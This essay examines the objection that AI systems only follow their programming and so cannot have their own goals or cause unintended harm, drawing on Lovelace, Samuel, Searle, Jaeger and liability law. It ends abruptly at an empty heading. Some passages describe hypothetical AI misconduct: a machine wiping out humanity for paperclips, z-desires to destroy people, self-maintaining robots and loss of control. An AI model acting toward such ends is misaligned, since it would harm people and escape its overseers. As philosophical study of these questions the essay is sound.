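# The "just following its programming" objection to AI goals and danger

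## What the objection claims

The "just following its programming" objection holds that an AI system cannot really choose anything, have goals of its own, or do harm its makers did not intend, because a computer carries out a program and each step follows from the one before. The argument is older than the electronic computer. Its best-known statement dates from 1843, when Ada Lovelace described a mechanical calculating engine. Today people often raise the objection in reply to warnings about dangerous AI, which usually concern a system that works toward an outcome nobody wanted. They argue that no such system can exist if machines can do only what people programmed them to do, and that the people to worry about are the ones giving the orders.

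### Three conclusions from one premise

The objection contains three separate inferences that people tend to state together. The no-choice inference is that because the machine is deterministic, it never really chooses. The no-goals inference is that because people programmed the machine, any purpose it appears to have is really theirs. The no-unintended-harm inference is that because people programmed the machine, any damage it does must be intended.

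Any one of these inferences can fail while the other two conclusions are true. A delivery robot might compare several routes and pick one, in whatever sense of picking would count as choice in a person. Its goal of getting a parcel to the right door comes entirely from the company that runs it, and the company has fenced off the routes so well that the robot cannot hurt anyone. This robot chooses, but it has no goal of its own and does no unintended harm. A small cleaning robot might, through a quirk of its construction, keep working its way back to the sunny end of a room, around chairs and past half-closed doors. Nobody gave it that goal, so the no-goals inference fails, even though the robot may have no free will and is too light to hurt anyone. Harm without choice or goals is the most common case. An irrigation timer set to the wrong date can flood a field, although it makes no choices,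 has no goals, and its manufacturer intended no flood.

The delivery robot is the most debatable of these examples. Christian List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, sets three conditions for free will: a thing must act toward goals on the basis of something like beliefs and desires, it must have alternatives open to it, and those beliefs and desires must make the difference to what it does. On his account, nothing can choose without having some goal. The example therefore depends on the words "of its own", since the robot has a goal, but the goal is the company's. His conditions do allow a thing to have goals without free will, because it could meet the condition about goals and fail one of the other two.

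Some philosophers think that nobody has free will, because everything people do follows from causes they did not control. Those philosophers do not usually deny that people want things or cause accidents. If people can have goals and cause accidents without free choice, then proving that machines cannot choose would not, by itself, show anything about what machines aim at or what damage they do.

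### Lovelace on the Analytical Engine

The Analytical Engine was a general-purpose mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never built. In 1842, as the historian Lisa Jardine recounts in *A Point of View*, Lovelace translated an article about it at Babbage's request and added a series of notes, which Classics in the History of Psychology reprints. Lovelace opens the last note, Note G, by cautioning against "exaggerated ideas" of the engine's powers. She observes that people tend to overrate a remarkable new thing at first, then undervalue it once they realize they have overrated it. She then writes that the engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and that it "can do whatever we know how to order it to perform."

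So the sentence began as a correction to hype, but Lovelace also took care not to understate what the engine could do. In Note F she points out that it could solve a formula nobody had ever worked out, as long as somebody knew the series of operations. Her example is the motion of the Moon. Of about 295 coefficients that astronomers had published to describe its irregularities, 14 differed in sign between calculations, and only 101 of the rest agreed exactly. She thought the engine would remove the most common source of such errors. She also knew that it could switch to a different procedure when a specified condition arose. But she denied that it could find the procedure itself. Somebody had to know how to order the work and prepare the engine's cards accordingly.

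Later readers have stated Lovelace's view more strongly than she did. Jardine attributes to Lovelace the conviction that machines would "only ever be able to do what we asked them to", and sides with her. "Only" is a fair reading of Lovelace's remark about originating. "Asked" is riskier because it can suggest what people want from a machine, which may differ from what they order it to do. Lovelace was writing about orders, and she makes no claim in the passage about goals or harm.

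Readers of Lovelace also disagree about what "originate" means. In 1950, Alan Turing took her claim to be that computers never surprise us, and rejected it. Sylvie Delacroix, a professor of law and ethics, argues in the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Can computers surprise us?* (2021) that this reading misses Lovelace's point. She uses the example of "move 37", a move by the Go-playing program AlphaGo that no expert had anticipated. It forced experts to rethink the game, but it was still one of the many moves the rules allow. For Delacroix, to originate something is to challenge the conventions one grew up with while remaining intelligible to the people who share them, and she doubts that today's learning machines can interpret conventions well enough to do that. If she is right, these machines lack a demanding kind of creativity. That doesn't support the inference that they can't cause unintended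 harm, because a machine doesn't need such creativity to do something its makers would have forbidden.

### Determinism, free will and compatibilism

A letter to *Times Higher Education* states the no-choice inference plainly. In February 2003 the paper had published Laurie Taylor's interview with the philosopher Daniel Dennett, *An outrageous optimist finds freedom in the cells* (2003). Dennett holds that freedom evolved and that determinism does not rule it out. Richard Wilson, a reader in Bicester, wrote in to agree that freedom evolved but deny that it could ever evolve in a robot. He argued that robots are deterministic: "the next state is the automatic outcome of the current state and inputs". He wrote that the computer he was using "has no choice" and is an automaton, while he is "a self-determining being". He added that engineers work to keep computers strictly deterministic, since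 one that wasn't would be malfunctioning.

Wilson then argues that brains are different because neurons are analogue and can oscillate, and oscillation, he writes, "defeats determinism: cause and effect merge". This is the weakest step in the letter. A pendulum oscillates, and its position and speed at one moment fix its swing at the next. Feedback makes it hard to say which event caused which, but a system full of feedback can still have only one possible next state. Wilson also allows that someone could build a brain from analogue silicon, so his case rests on determinism alone, not on machines being lifeless. Whether it succeeds depends on whether determinism rules out choice.

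Determinism is the view that the state of the world at one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes everything that happens afterwards. Wilson applies the same idea to a single machine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* distinguishes determinism from fatalism and predictability, which people often confuse with it. Fatalism is the view that certain events will happen no matter what anyone does. Predictability is also separate, because a deterministic system can be so sensitive to small differences in its starting point that no one living in the world could forecast it. The makers of a deterministic machine therefore do not necessarily know what it will do.

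Free will is harder to define because its definition is itself disputed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Free Will* (2002) defines it as "a significant kind of control over one's actions". Most accounts connect it with moral responsibility, as the control a person must have had for blame or praise to make sense. Some philosophers think this control requires the ability to have done otherwise, while others care more about whether the person is the source of the action.

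Compatibilism is the thesis that free will and determinism can both be real. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* (2004) sets out the two main arguments of its opponents, the incompatibilists. The first is that if the past and the laws of nature leave only one possible future, nobody could ever have done otherwise. The second is that if conditions that guaranteed an action were in place before the agent was born, the agent is not the action's ultimate source. Traces of both appear in Wilson's letter, the first in the phrase "automatic outcome" and the second in "self-determining being". Some compatibilists answer that a person can have the ability to do otherwise even in a deterministic world. Others deny that free will requires that ability, or that it requires the agent to be the action's ultimate source.

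Compatibilism is the most common view among professional philosophers. *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2023) reports a survey on 100 philosophical questions, and 1,758 people answered the one about free will. According to PhilPapers' *Free will* results, 59% accepted or leaned towards compatibilism, 19% favoured libertarianism (here, the view that people have free will and that determinism is therefore false), and 11% favoured the view that there is no free will. In the comparison with the 2009 survey, the compatibilist share rose from 59% to 63%.

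Most philosophers reject the general principle behind the step from "deterministic" to "no choice", so that step needs an argument. They could be wrong, and the question they were asked did not mention machines. Wilson may still be right about his own computer. List thinks that an AI system could in principle have free will, but he would deny it to a chess computer or a thermostat, because a simple mechanical description explains both perfectly well. On a view like his, a word processor lacks choice because of its simplicity rather than its determinism.

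### Three senses of "programmed"

The other two inferences depend less on determinism than on the word "programmed", which has at least three meanings in this debate. A chess program shows how these meanings differ.

Suppose a programmer writes a chess program by hand. It looks several moves ahead, scores each position, and plays the move that leads to the best score. One of the scoring rules gives the highest score to any position from which checkmate is certain. Late in a game, the program has an easy win. Many moves keep checkmate certain, so they all get the same score, and the program plays whichever comes first on its list. The same thing happens on the turns that follow. The program moves its king back and forth and never delivers checkmate, and eventually the opponent claims a draw.

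The program was programmed to do that in two senses but not in a third. It was in the *executed* sense, because every step the machine took followed from its code and its current state. It was also in the *authored* sense, because a person wrote the rule that produces the behaviour, though without picturing the shuffling king. It was not in the *intended* sense, because the programmer wanted a program that wins. The fix is a line of code that ranks a quick mate above a slow one.

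A program can also follow its programming in the executed sense but not in the authored sense. Suppose that instead of writing scoring rules, the programmer lets the program automatically adjust a large set of numbers over many thousands of games, keeping the adjustments that help it win. Engineers call this process training, and in a neural network they call the numbers weights. The finished program still executes its code at every step, but no person wrote the rule it uses to prefer one position to another, and perhaps no person could state it.

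The objection is persuasive largely because people shift between these meanings when they make it. They start with "a computer only ever executes its program", which is true of practically every computer in use. This becomes "so it does what its programmers told it to do", which is a claim about authorship, and then "so it does what its programmers wanted". Each claim sounds like a restatement of the one before, and the word "programmed" fits all three. But the first is compatible with any behaviour, including a disaster, since a machine running amok is also executing its program. The third would rule out unintended harm if it were true, but the first doesn't support it. People often reach the no-goals inference by a similar shift, arguing that because the machine executes code that people wrote, any purpose in the machine must be theirs.

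The slide between senses is easy to miss because all three senses apply to familiar machines. A pocket calculator executes its program, an engineer wrote the rules for addition, and the engineer wanted correct sums. Decades of well-tested devices have given people good reason to expect all three together, and for a calculator they are right. The expectation is unreliable when the program is large, when the people who wrote it did not foresee the conditions it would meet, or when training replaced hand-written rules.

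Many AI systems also use randomness. A chatbot typically draws each next word at random from a weighted list of candidates, so the same question can get different answers. This randomness doesn't create or remove goals. A chess program that broke ties by rolling a die would be playing to win as much, or as little, as before.

### Where opinions divide

People have taken four positions on the objection. The computer scientist Arthur Samuel, after writing a program that learned to play checkers, argued that nothing comes out of a machine that people did not put in. Others grant that machines can surprise their makers but insist that only living or conscious things have goals of their own. Dennett rejects the no-choice inference, arguing that a deterministic thing can have real options. Many people who warn about AI don't rely on his argument, because they hold that a system can be dangerous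 without having a will.

The practical dispute depends on three questions, and much of the disagreement about free will could stay unsettled without affecting it. Is the behaviour that a system acquires in training programmed, in the sense that someone wrote it? Can a machine that follows its program exactly still do harm that nobody intended? Do trained systems pursue goals, or do they only appear to?

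## The view that nothing comes out of a machine that was not put in

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science* in 1960, the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that machines might come to dominate people as they grew more capable. Arthur Samuel, then at IBM, replied in the same journal that September. He wrote that a machine "is not a genie" and "does not possess a will", and that, apart from an occasional malfunction, "nothing comes out which has not been put in" (reprinted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*).

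In 1949, Wiener himself cited old fables of genies in bottles in a draft article for *The New York Times* about the coming machine age, according to Pessimists Archive, a newsletter about past fears of new technology. He took their lesson to be that people with the power to realize their wishes will probably use it stupidly, and he predicted that machines would do what people asked rather than what they ought to have asked. Samuel's principle is compatible with that prediction, because a foolish request is still something a person put into the machine.

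### Where a machine's purposes come from

Samuel wrote that a machine's apparent intentions are either the programmer's own, "as specified in advance", or "subsidiary intentions derived from these" by rules that the programmer also supplied. So a machine can seem to have purposes that the programmer never wrote out. Suppose an engineer programs a warehouse robot to fetch boxes and gives it a general method of planning by working backwards from the task to whatever has to happen first. When a shutter blocks the aisle, the robot goes to the switch that raises it, though the engineer never mentioned switches. On Samuel's account, the robot's apparent wish to reach the switch still comes from the engineer, who supplied both the goal of fetching boxes and the method that led from boxes to switches.

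This version of the view is much harder to refute than the slogan. A machine that surprises its programmer doesn't refute it, because Samuel's claim is about where a purpose comes from, not whether anyone foresaw it. But the view is also less comforting than the slogan suggests. If the same switch also cuts the power to the cold store next door, the robot's subsidiary purpose of reaching the switch still derives from the engineer's instructions by the engineer's rules, even though the engineer would have forbidden it.

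The meaning of Samuel's principle depends on how much his exception for malfunctions covers. When a component burns out and a machine prints a wrong total, the machine has stopped carrying out its program, and nobody put the wrong total in. But if a programmer types a plus sign where a minus sign belongs, the machine adds as instructed, and the programmer did put that plus sign in. Samuel calls malfunctions infrequent, which fits burnt-out components better than programming mistakes. If the exception covered everything the programmer did not want, the principle would be trivially true, because every unwanted result would count as a malfunction. The fairer reading is therefore the narrow one, in which programming mistakes are not malfunctions. On that reading, "put in" means roughly "authored", and a machine can still produce a great deal that nobody intended.

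Samuel ends the passage by arguing that anyone who disagrees with him must either "believe in magic" or believe that the human will is an illusion and that people's actions are "as mechanical as the machine's". His reasoning seems to be that a will must have a source. If a machine's will did not come from its instructions, it would come from nowhere, which would be magic. If it did come from them, carrying out instructions would be enough to produce a will, and the human will might be nothing more than that. Samuel evidently expected his readers to find both options unacceptable.

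The second option, however, combines two claims, that earlier causes fix what people do and that the will is an illusion. Compatibilists think the first can be true without the second. The dilemma is therefore a problem only for people who already agree with Samuel that a mechanical will would not be a will. Some of his colleagues disagreed, and Burck (1964), in the *Fortune* article *Will the computer outwit man?*, reported that the AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon thought a human being "no more or less determinate than the computer". In their view, genes program a person at birth, and what the person then becomes depends on how he or she absorbs and uses what life supplies.

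### The machine as complex as a brain

Burck also reported Samuel's own views. By 1964 there had been a good deal of machine learning, including Samuel's checkers program, which had improved with experience until it consistently beat him. He expected programs that would modify their own rules, others that would modify the way they modified them, and even programs that would instruct one machine to design and build a more powerful one. But he thought none of this would give a machine a will of its own, because it could do none of these things "until it has been shown how to proceed". He believed that teaching a machine to be intelligent takes more understanding than the machine's own performance requires, so people would have to keep getting wiser to build cleverer machines.

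He did acknowledge that people might one day build a machine as complex as the brain that would act independently of them, a possibility Burck calls an "apparent exception". Researchers were already building small devices along these lines. The best known was Cornell psychologist Frank Rosenblatt's Perceptron, which got better at recognizing letters and numbers as successful responses automatically strengthened its connections. Burck writes that such techniques might, in theory, produce "a monster capable of acting independently of man".

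Samuel's first answer was that the brain's complexity made this highly unlikely. Too little was known about how the brain connects its cells, and he thought building a reasonable copy was about as likely as every American having a heart attack on the same night. Burck adds that others estimated the parts alone would cost more than $1 quintillion. That figure doesn't seem to match the prices Burck quotes, at which 10 billion cells with an average of 100 connections each would cost around $10 billion.

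His second answer was that the odds would improve only as people came to understand thinking better, and that their ability to control a mechanical brain would improve along with their understanding. If that is right, the exception is harmless, because nobody could build the independent machine without also learning how to control it. But this is a forecast about engineering, and it would be false if people could make a machine more capable by adjusting it automatically, as Rosenblatt did, without understanding what the adjustments had produced.

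Samuel held to his position for the rest of his career. His *Artificial Intelligence* (1962) called the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man". Nearly twenty years later the mathematician P. R. Masani asked him to comment on an early paper that Wiener wrote before he grew so alarmed. It traced the dangers of the machine to "our own stupidities and shortcomings" rather than to any independent will. Samuel (1981) replied that computers had become far more complex since then but that "the conclusion is still valid". In a draft of his comments he complained that Wiener's later followers did civilization a disservice by "flaying the computer for man's failings". Samuel thus accepted that computers could do harm but held that people should take the blame when they did.

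### The view after ChatGPT

Rainer Rehak's *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise* (2025) restates this view for the age of chatbots. Rehak distinguishes agency from behaviour. Agency, he says, implies an intention of one's own, an internal representation of the situation, the possibility of a different outcome, a conscious decision and, ultimately, responsibility. He argues that AI systems have none of these, that outsiders set their "intentions", and that the systems behave deterministically.

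A chatbot that gives two different answers to the same question looks like a counterexample to that last claim. Rehak replies that the variation comes from "deliberately built-in random parameters". He seems right that this gives the chatbot no agency. It is less clear that the results are the developers' own in any strong sense, since they chose to make the answers vary but did not choose each answer.

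Rehak gives a similar account of the word "autonomous". It meant self-government in politics, and engineers borrowed it for machines that have some flexibility in how they reach a goal, unlike a conveyor belt or an assembly-line robot that repeats a fixed sequence. A self-driving car can choose when to change lanes, but people set the destination and the rules of the road, so he prefers the term "automated driving".

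He also points out that manufacturers and operators modify a system when it fails to serve its purpose, and he takes this as a further sign that the system is a tool. This is weak evidence, because farmers also retrain sheepdogs that bother the sheep, and the retraining does not show that the dog had no aims of its own. If anything, the need for correction shows that the system was doing something its owners did not intend.

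The view has also shifted a little since Samuel traced a machine's intentions to rules that a programmer specified. Rehak writes that AI systems "output exactly what their model architecture and data dictate", and a large language model's data consist of vast amounts of text by people who never heard of the project. Counting this text as input makes the principle easier to defend, because almost anything a chatbot produces has some source in its data. It also weakens the link between the input and the programmer's intentions, because a sentence from a stranger's blog doesn't express what the programmer wanted the machine to do, as a rule in the code does.

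Rehak says that the outcomes of AI systems are primarily the result of design decisions "as long as there is no AGI" (artificial general intelligence), which he describes as a supposed system with autonomous learning, motivation and consciousness. He notes that many experts doubt a digital computer could ever be one. Still, the qualification limits his argument to the machines people have built so far.

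A 2020 essay in The American Scholar makes a more sweeping case. It starts from Lovelace's remark that the Analytical Engine can do whatever people know how to order it to perform. The essayist says that most readers take this as a limit, but that it also means the machine can do *all* that people know how to order. He argues that this explains the amazing feats of computers without crediting the computers with thought. Someone did the thinking earlier, when working out the algorithm, and the computer preserves it the way a can preserves food. He adds that assuming intelligence must originate where it comes out is like assuming there is an orchestra inside a CD player or a farm in the refrigerator.

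The comparison works well for a program that carries out a procedure its author understood. The essayist acknowledges that machine learning is a harder case. He describes a program that learns from thousands of examples to pick out pictures of cats, and he grants that nobody knows which features it uses. It might be relying on one pixel in the upper right corner that was lit in every cat picture in the training examples. He expects investigators to work out eventually what such programs are doing, at which point they will seem like "just more software". He may be right, but explaining the pixel rule afterwards would not mean that anyone had written it into the program.

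Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist then at the University of Bath, and Philip Kime reach a similar conclusion in *Just an Artifact* by asking why people find it hard to accept. They describe AI programs as artefacts that people design, commission and operate for a purpose. Computers can magnify human mistakes, but so can levers, pulleys and organized government. They argue that people fear ambitious machines because people identify with machines too readily. Humans long defined themselves by what set them apart from other animals, chiefly language and reason, so a machine that displays a little of either now seems like one of us. Humans want power, so they assume that any other intelligent thing wants it too. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion, had no representation of power in its program, apart perhaps from the values it gave to pieces and positions.

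Bryson and Kime locate the real danger in misuse, "either through carelessness or malevolence", by the people in control, and their recommendations follow from this. A credit card company may use a learning program to flag suspicious purchases, but an employee then phones the customer, and nobody goes to jail solely because a program flagged a purchase. They would apply the same precautions, such as auditing, to any AI system that people could meaningfully describe as having motives. They thus allow that such a system might exist, but deny that it would call for a new kind of fear.

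### Keeping the blame on people

These authors care about the wording because they think false talk of machine agents harms people. Rehak writes that people who say AI takes away jobs lose sight of the managers who decided that cutting jobs would be profitable. When a chatbot gives false information, he thinks people should complain to the company that operates it, because the company has interests and may know the truth. Treating an AI system as an independent agent, he writes, "only diverts from the actually responsible organizations".

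The essayist in *The American Scholar* applies the same thought to weapons. He recalls a 1984 Senate hearing about a proposed system of orbiting lasers that would destroy Soviet missiles just after launch. Officials explained that the system would have to react so fast that the president might need to cede the decision to a computer. Senator Paul Tsongas suggested running R2-D2 for president. The essayist thinks both sides misdescribed the choice. People would be deciding either way, and the question was whether the president would give his orders on the spot or program them into the system beforehand. A designer has time to test and debug but may overlook something, while an operator sees the actual situation but may panic. A debate about whether "man or machine" should decide leaves out that comparison.

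He acknowledges that the programmer of a robot that kills someone may be long gone or impossible to identify, and may be horrified by what the robot did. But "if anyone is responsible", he writes, it is the programmer or the commander who sent a machine without common sense into a situation that required it. This worry dates back to at least 1964, when Burck reported a warning that David L. Johnson and Arthur Kobler had published in *Science*. They thought that computers were encouraging people to "escape from responsibility", because a machine's neat answer can seem to relieve everybody of the need to judge.

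The philosopher Deborah Johnson developed the moral position more fully in *Computer Systems: Moral Entities but Not Moral Agents* (2006). She argues that a computer system, unlike a rock, is morally relevant because its designers have built into it a readiness to behave in certain ways. But it has no mental states and so no intentions to act. When a system harms someone, she would examine the designer, system and user together, but blame only the people. Her account improves on the slogan that machines are "just tools" because it lets a critic say that a system embodies bad choices while still holding the people who made those choices responsible.

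All of them face the difficulty that the people may have an excuse too. Andreas Matthias described this problem in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), a paper about machines that keep learning after they leave the factory. We usually hold someone responsible for an outcome only if they had enough knowledge and control to prevent it. Matthias argues that the makers and operators of a learning machine cannot, in principle, predict what it will come to do, so it would be unjust to hold them responsible for it. He adds that the machine is not an appropriate target for blame either. In his view, society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or live with harms for which nobody can justly be held responsible.

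Matthias's gap does not depend on the machine having a will. If he is right, insisting that the machine is only an artefact does not put the blame back on its maker, because the maker's excuse is ignorance, which does not depend on what we call the machine. Part of the answer is that ignorance can itself be a fault. A company that releases a product knowing that it cannot predict the product's behaviour can be blamed for that choice, much as the essayist blames the commander who dispatches the robot.

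Another legal answer is to separate paying for harm from being at fault for it. A dog that chases a cyclist has a goal that its owner never gave it and may have tried to train out of it. In many places the owner must still pay for the cyclist's injuries, although some require proof that the owner knew the dog was dangerous. Employers also routinely pay for injuries that their employees cause at work, even though employees have goals of their own. So a court can hold the maker of a goal-directed machine liable without denying that the machine has goals. This does not fully close Matthias's gap, because a victim may want someone to blame as well as compensation.

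A belief can be true even if holding it has bad consequences. If calling machines agents helps companies evade responsibility, that is a good reason to watch how companies use the word, but it does not show that the machines lack goals.

### What the law says

California outlawed this evasion in Assembly Bill 316, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in October 2025 and which took effect on 1 January 2026. Defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed a plaintiff may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute that the system caused the harm, argue that the harm was not foreseeable, or point to someone else's fault. The unforeseeability defence leaves some room for Matthias's problem.

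The bill defines AI systems as varying in their level of autonomy and working from "explicit or implicit objectives", but it bars defendants from using that autonomy as a defense. The legislators therefore did not have to decide what kind of thing an AI system is.

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, Directive 2024/2853, counts software, including AI, as a product and makes manufacturers liable for damage from defective products whether or not they were negligent. Courts judging whether a product is defective must consider its ability to keep learning after its release. The recitals, which explain the directive's purpose, add that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and the rules cover products that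 reach the market after that date.

An injured person must still show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, though a court may presume either point when the technology makes proof excessively difficult. Manufacturers also keep a defence for defects that nobody could have discovered with existing scientific knowledge, unless a member state removes it. But under the directive, a machine's ability to surprise its maker is mostly a reason to hold the maker liable, whereas Matthias treated it as an excuse.

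### Which inferences the view needs

This view needs only one of the three inferences, the one about goals. Samuel, Rehak and the essayist all maintain that whatever purpose a machine seems to have came from people. Even this can be just a claim about where the purpose came from. Concluding that the purpose is not the machine's own takes a further premise, since much of what people want also came from somewhere else, including their genes and their parents. Samuel tried to supply that premise with his dilemma, but it fails against anyone who thinks that a mechanical will could be a real one.

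The view does not depend on the no-choice inference. Samuel denies that machines have a will, and Rehak stresses that they are deterministic, but neither needs determinism to trace a machine's purposes back to its makers. Rehak thinks a chatbot with random outputs has no more agency than one without them, so on his view determinism cannot be why chatbots lack agency.

The people who hold this view mostly reject the inference that programmed machines can do no unintended harm. The essayist says that robots will do what we have told them to do, "not necessarily what we want them to do". Rehak acknowledges that organizations' use of AI sometimes has "unintended side-effects". Someone who quotes Samuel's principle to show that AI can do only what its makers want claims more than the principle's best defenders do.

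Several of these authors nevertheless dismiss the fear that machines might get out of control. The essayist calls it baseless, and in 1981 Samuel thought events had shown Wiener's fears to be largely unjustified. They usually argue that machines have no will or motives, but this is reassuring only if a machine needs motives to get out of control. Bryson and Kime themselves give an example that counts against this. Internet worms, programs that copy themselves from one computer to another, have disabled machines around the world by monopolizing their processors. This can happen, they write, "without intent either by the programmer or the program".

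## The view that only living or conscious things have goals of their own

Some philosophers and biologists think that only conscious things, or only living things, have goals of their own. They would deny that a machine had such goals even if it ran partly on chance and no person had written its rules, because they think it would be neither conscious nor alive. Samuel would have had trouble tracing that machine's purposes back to a programmer. This objection is stronger than his because it does not depend on determinism or on who wrote the code. In *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, Johannes Jaeger (2023) calls an algorithm an automatic procedure that requires no agency, even if it chooses some of its steps at random.

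Requiring life and requiring consciousness can lead to different answers about what has goals. On Jaeger's view, a bacterium that swims towards food has a goal, even though it has no thoughts or intentions. The philosopher John Searle holds that motivation is real only in something capable of consciousness. If bacteria are not conscious, his view implies that the bacterium only behaves as though it wanted the food.

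### Searle on why computers want nothing

Searle's argument starts from intentionality, which in philosophy means being about something. The word has little to do with doing things on purpose. A belief that it is raining is about the weather, and a desire for soup is about soup. The words in an encyclopedia are about things too, but only because people use them that way. Philosophers who accept this contrast call the encyclopedia's intentionality *derived* and a thinker's *original*, or intrinsic.

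Dennett illustrates derived intentionality with the coin detector in an American soft-drink machine. When somebody inserts a quarter, the detector goes into a physical state that we can read as "this is a quarter". Certain metal slugs put it into the same state, and we call that a mistake only because the owners want quarters. Suppose someone ships the machine to Panama, where some quarter-balboa coins have the same size, weight and metal as American quarters. If the new owners choose the detector because it accepts those coins, the same state comes to mean "this is a quarter-balboa" and an American quarter counts as a slug, although nothing inside the detector has changed. Dennett and Searle agree about this machine, but Searle thinks human minds are different in kind and Dennett does not.

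For Searle, every computer is like the coin detector, however complicated its program. His best-known argument for this is the Chinese room, which dates from 1980. In the version he wrote for Scientific American, he sits in a room with baskets of Chinese symbols and a rule book. People outside hand in symbols, and he follows the rules to hand other symbols back. The rules are so good that his answers could pass for a native speaker's, yet he understands no Chinese. A computer running the same program would have nothing he lacks, so he concludes that following rules for handling symbols cannot by itself produce understanding.

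He applied this thinking to AI danger in "What Your Computer Can't Know", a review in the October 9, 2014 issue of The New York Review of Books. The review distinguishes facts that hold whatever anyone thinks from facts that depend on an observer, according to a summary on the educational site COVE, *John R. Searle, "What Your Computer Can't Know" (2014)*. Human consciousness is a fact of the first kind. But when a computer adds 2 and 2 and outputs 4, Searle thinks the output is insignificant until a person interprets it.

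One of the books under review was Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which warned about machines far more intelligent than people. Searle argued, roughly, that a desire has to be about something, and that a computer's states are about things only to the people who use it, so the computer has no desires of its own. A machine would need a desire of its own to set out by itself to destroy humanity. He concluded that superintelligent computers "rising up and killing us, all by themselves" are not a real danger. Levine, in *John Searle explains why computers will not become our overlords*, takes him to mean that computers are dangerous only when people misuse them, as people can misuse fire or nuclear reactions.

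The weak point is the claim that a machine without real desires would not be dangerous. Bill Hibbard (2014), in *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"*, replies that the danger lies in what a machine does, whether or not it is conscious. Searle himself grants that appropriate behaviour is enough when a computer flies a plane or wins at chess, but he thinks the malice of a "maliciously motivated superintelligence" would have to be real. That exception is fair if people are afraid of malice, but a machine can kill without it, as an autopilot does if it flies a plane into a mountain. Bostrom's favourite example is a machine that wipes out humanity, also without malice, because people would get in the way of its making paperclips.

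Hibbard also attacks Searle's remark that inner mental processes matter and external behaviour does not. This seems less fair, because Searle was writing there about building an artificial brain that does what real brains do, and someone with that aim has good reason to care about the processes. But the remark would be a poor guide to whether the artificial brain was safe.

In *Does the 'Chinese room' argument preclude a robot uprising?*, Olle Häggström accepts the Chinese room argument for the sake of discussion, though he does not find it convincing. Searle has admitted that a computer program might in principle duplicate all the outward behaviour of a human brain. Häggström points out that such a duplicate would contain structures that function as desires, even if it felt nothing. He calls them z-desires, short for "zombie desires".

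Häggström gives a simpler example from computer chess. A program that trains by playing against versions of itself might learn to highly value having both rooks on the c-file, one of the columns of the board, when the pawns are arranged in a certain way. It will then tend to move its rooks there, although no programmer told it to. Searle can say that the program only z-wants its rooks on the c-file, but it still moves them there. Häggström asks why a superintelligent machine could not form a z-desire to wipe out humanity in the same way.

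A defender of Searle could answer that the z-desire about rooks serves the z-desire to win, and that people supplied the z-desire to win. Samuel would have said the same. But Searle finds it "easy to imagine" a conscious mind programming robots to kill every human they recognize, so he already accepts that machines without consciousness can hunt people. The remaining dispute is whether a person must have chosen the target, and it is hard to see how the machine's lack of consciousness could settle that.

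The statistician I. J. Good had dealt with a version of the objection half a century earlier, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962). He recalled a cliché from the first computing symposia, that a computer will do only what people program it to do "except when it goes wrong", and thought it was beginning to wear thin. He also imagined machines that could make useful political and economic suggestions if people "motivated" them properly. Good considered the objection that machines can't be motivated because they feel no pleasure or pain. He answered that homing missiles "behave as if they were motivated", and added that perhaps machines could feel after all.

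A heat-seeking missile detects the direction of a hot engine and steers toward it, turning when the aircraft turns. It feels nothing, and engineers chose its purpose, yet the pilot has to treat it as a pursuer. Good's example shows that something can keep adjusting its course toward an outcome without feeling any desire for it, although in people the desire and the adjusting usually go together. This does not refute Searle's account of desire, since Searle could agree that the missile only behaves *as if* it wanted to hit the aircraft.

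### Goals and staying alive

Jaeger and Francis Heylighen, who works at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, base their arguments on life rather than consciousness. Their central idea is autopoiesis, or self-production, which means that a living thing continually makes its own parts. In Jaeger's example of a single cell, the metabolism makes proteins and fats, some of which form a membrane that controls what enters and leaves and keeps conditions inside the cell within narrow limits. The proteins fold into working shapes only under those conditions. The metabolism needs the working proteins, and the cell dies if this loop stops.

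Jaeger argues that an organism's first goal is therefore to keep itself going, and that "nobody told it to do so". It seeks food and avoids poison because this keeps the loop running. A program has no such loop. People supply its objective, its data and the computer it runs on, and they can store it, erase it and load it again without affecting how well it works. Jaeger grants that algorithms can have purposes, and even some autonomy, since they can choose among tasks without direct human intervention. But he thinks they always do this on behalf of some person or organization. On his view, a self-driving car's goals belong to the people it serves.

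Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, adds an account of how living things came to have values. Natural selection eliminates animals that make bad choices, but those that survive have inherited mechanisms that rule out many bad choices in advance. A bitter taste makes an animal spit out a berry before the berry can poison it. Pain and fear also help animals avoid harm, and people can imagine a painful outcome and avoid it before they feel anything. Heylighen thinks that an organism's values consist of many such mechanisms, which evolved at different times and often conflict.

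Language models are different because developers train them to predict text and then to give answers that people approve of. Heylighen says this gives them acquired preferences but no inherent values. He calls them "allotelic", meaning their goals come from others. When a user asks for something, the model can at most form subordinate goals that serve the request. He concludes that language models have no autonomous goals, and therefore no motive to mislead, enslave or exterminate people.

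As evidence, Heylighen points out that if the power to a data centre failed, the AI would stop running and do nothing to restore the power. This is true of most software, but not of all machines. A robot vacuum cleaner is not alive, but it returns to its charging dock when its battery runs low because its makers programmed it to. Heylighen gives good reason to think that such a machine does not value its own survival, but it may still act to keep itself running.

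Jaeger says that algorithms depend on people for their effects on the world, acting either by influencing their users or through motors and other equipment that people attach to them. This remark has a similar limit. A homing missile also depends on fins that somebody attached, and it is no less dangerous for that once launched.

Human goals also fit this account less well than a bacterium's do. A person on hunger strike may starve for a cause, and that goal is as much the person's own as any goal is. Jaeger says that most self-sacrifice in nature benefits offspring or other members of the species, and he treats human suicide as a rare exception that takes considerable effort. But people also spend years on stamp collections and crossword puzzles, which do nothing to keep them or anyone else alive. Perhaps only living things can care about anything, but they can care about almost anything.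 That view is reasonable, but it makes the connection between goals and survival indirect, so something other than self-maintenance would have to explain what makes a particular goal someone's own.

### Dennett's robot

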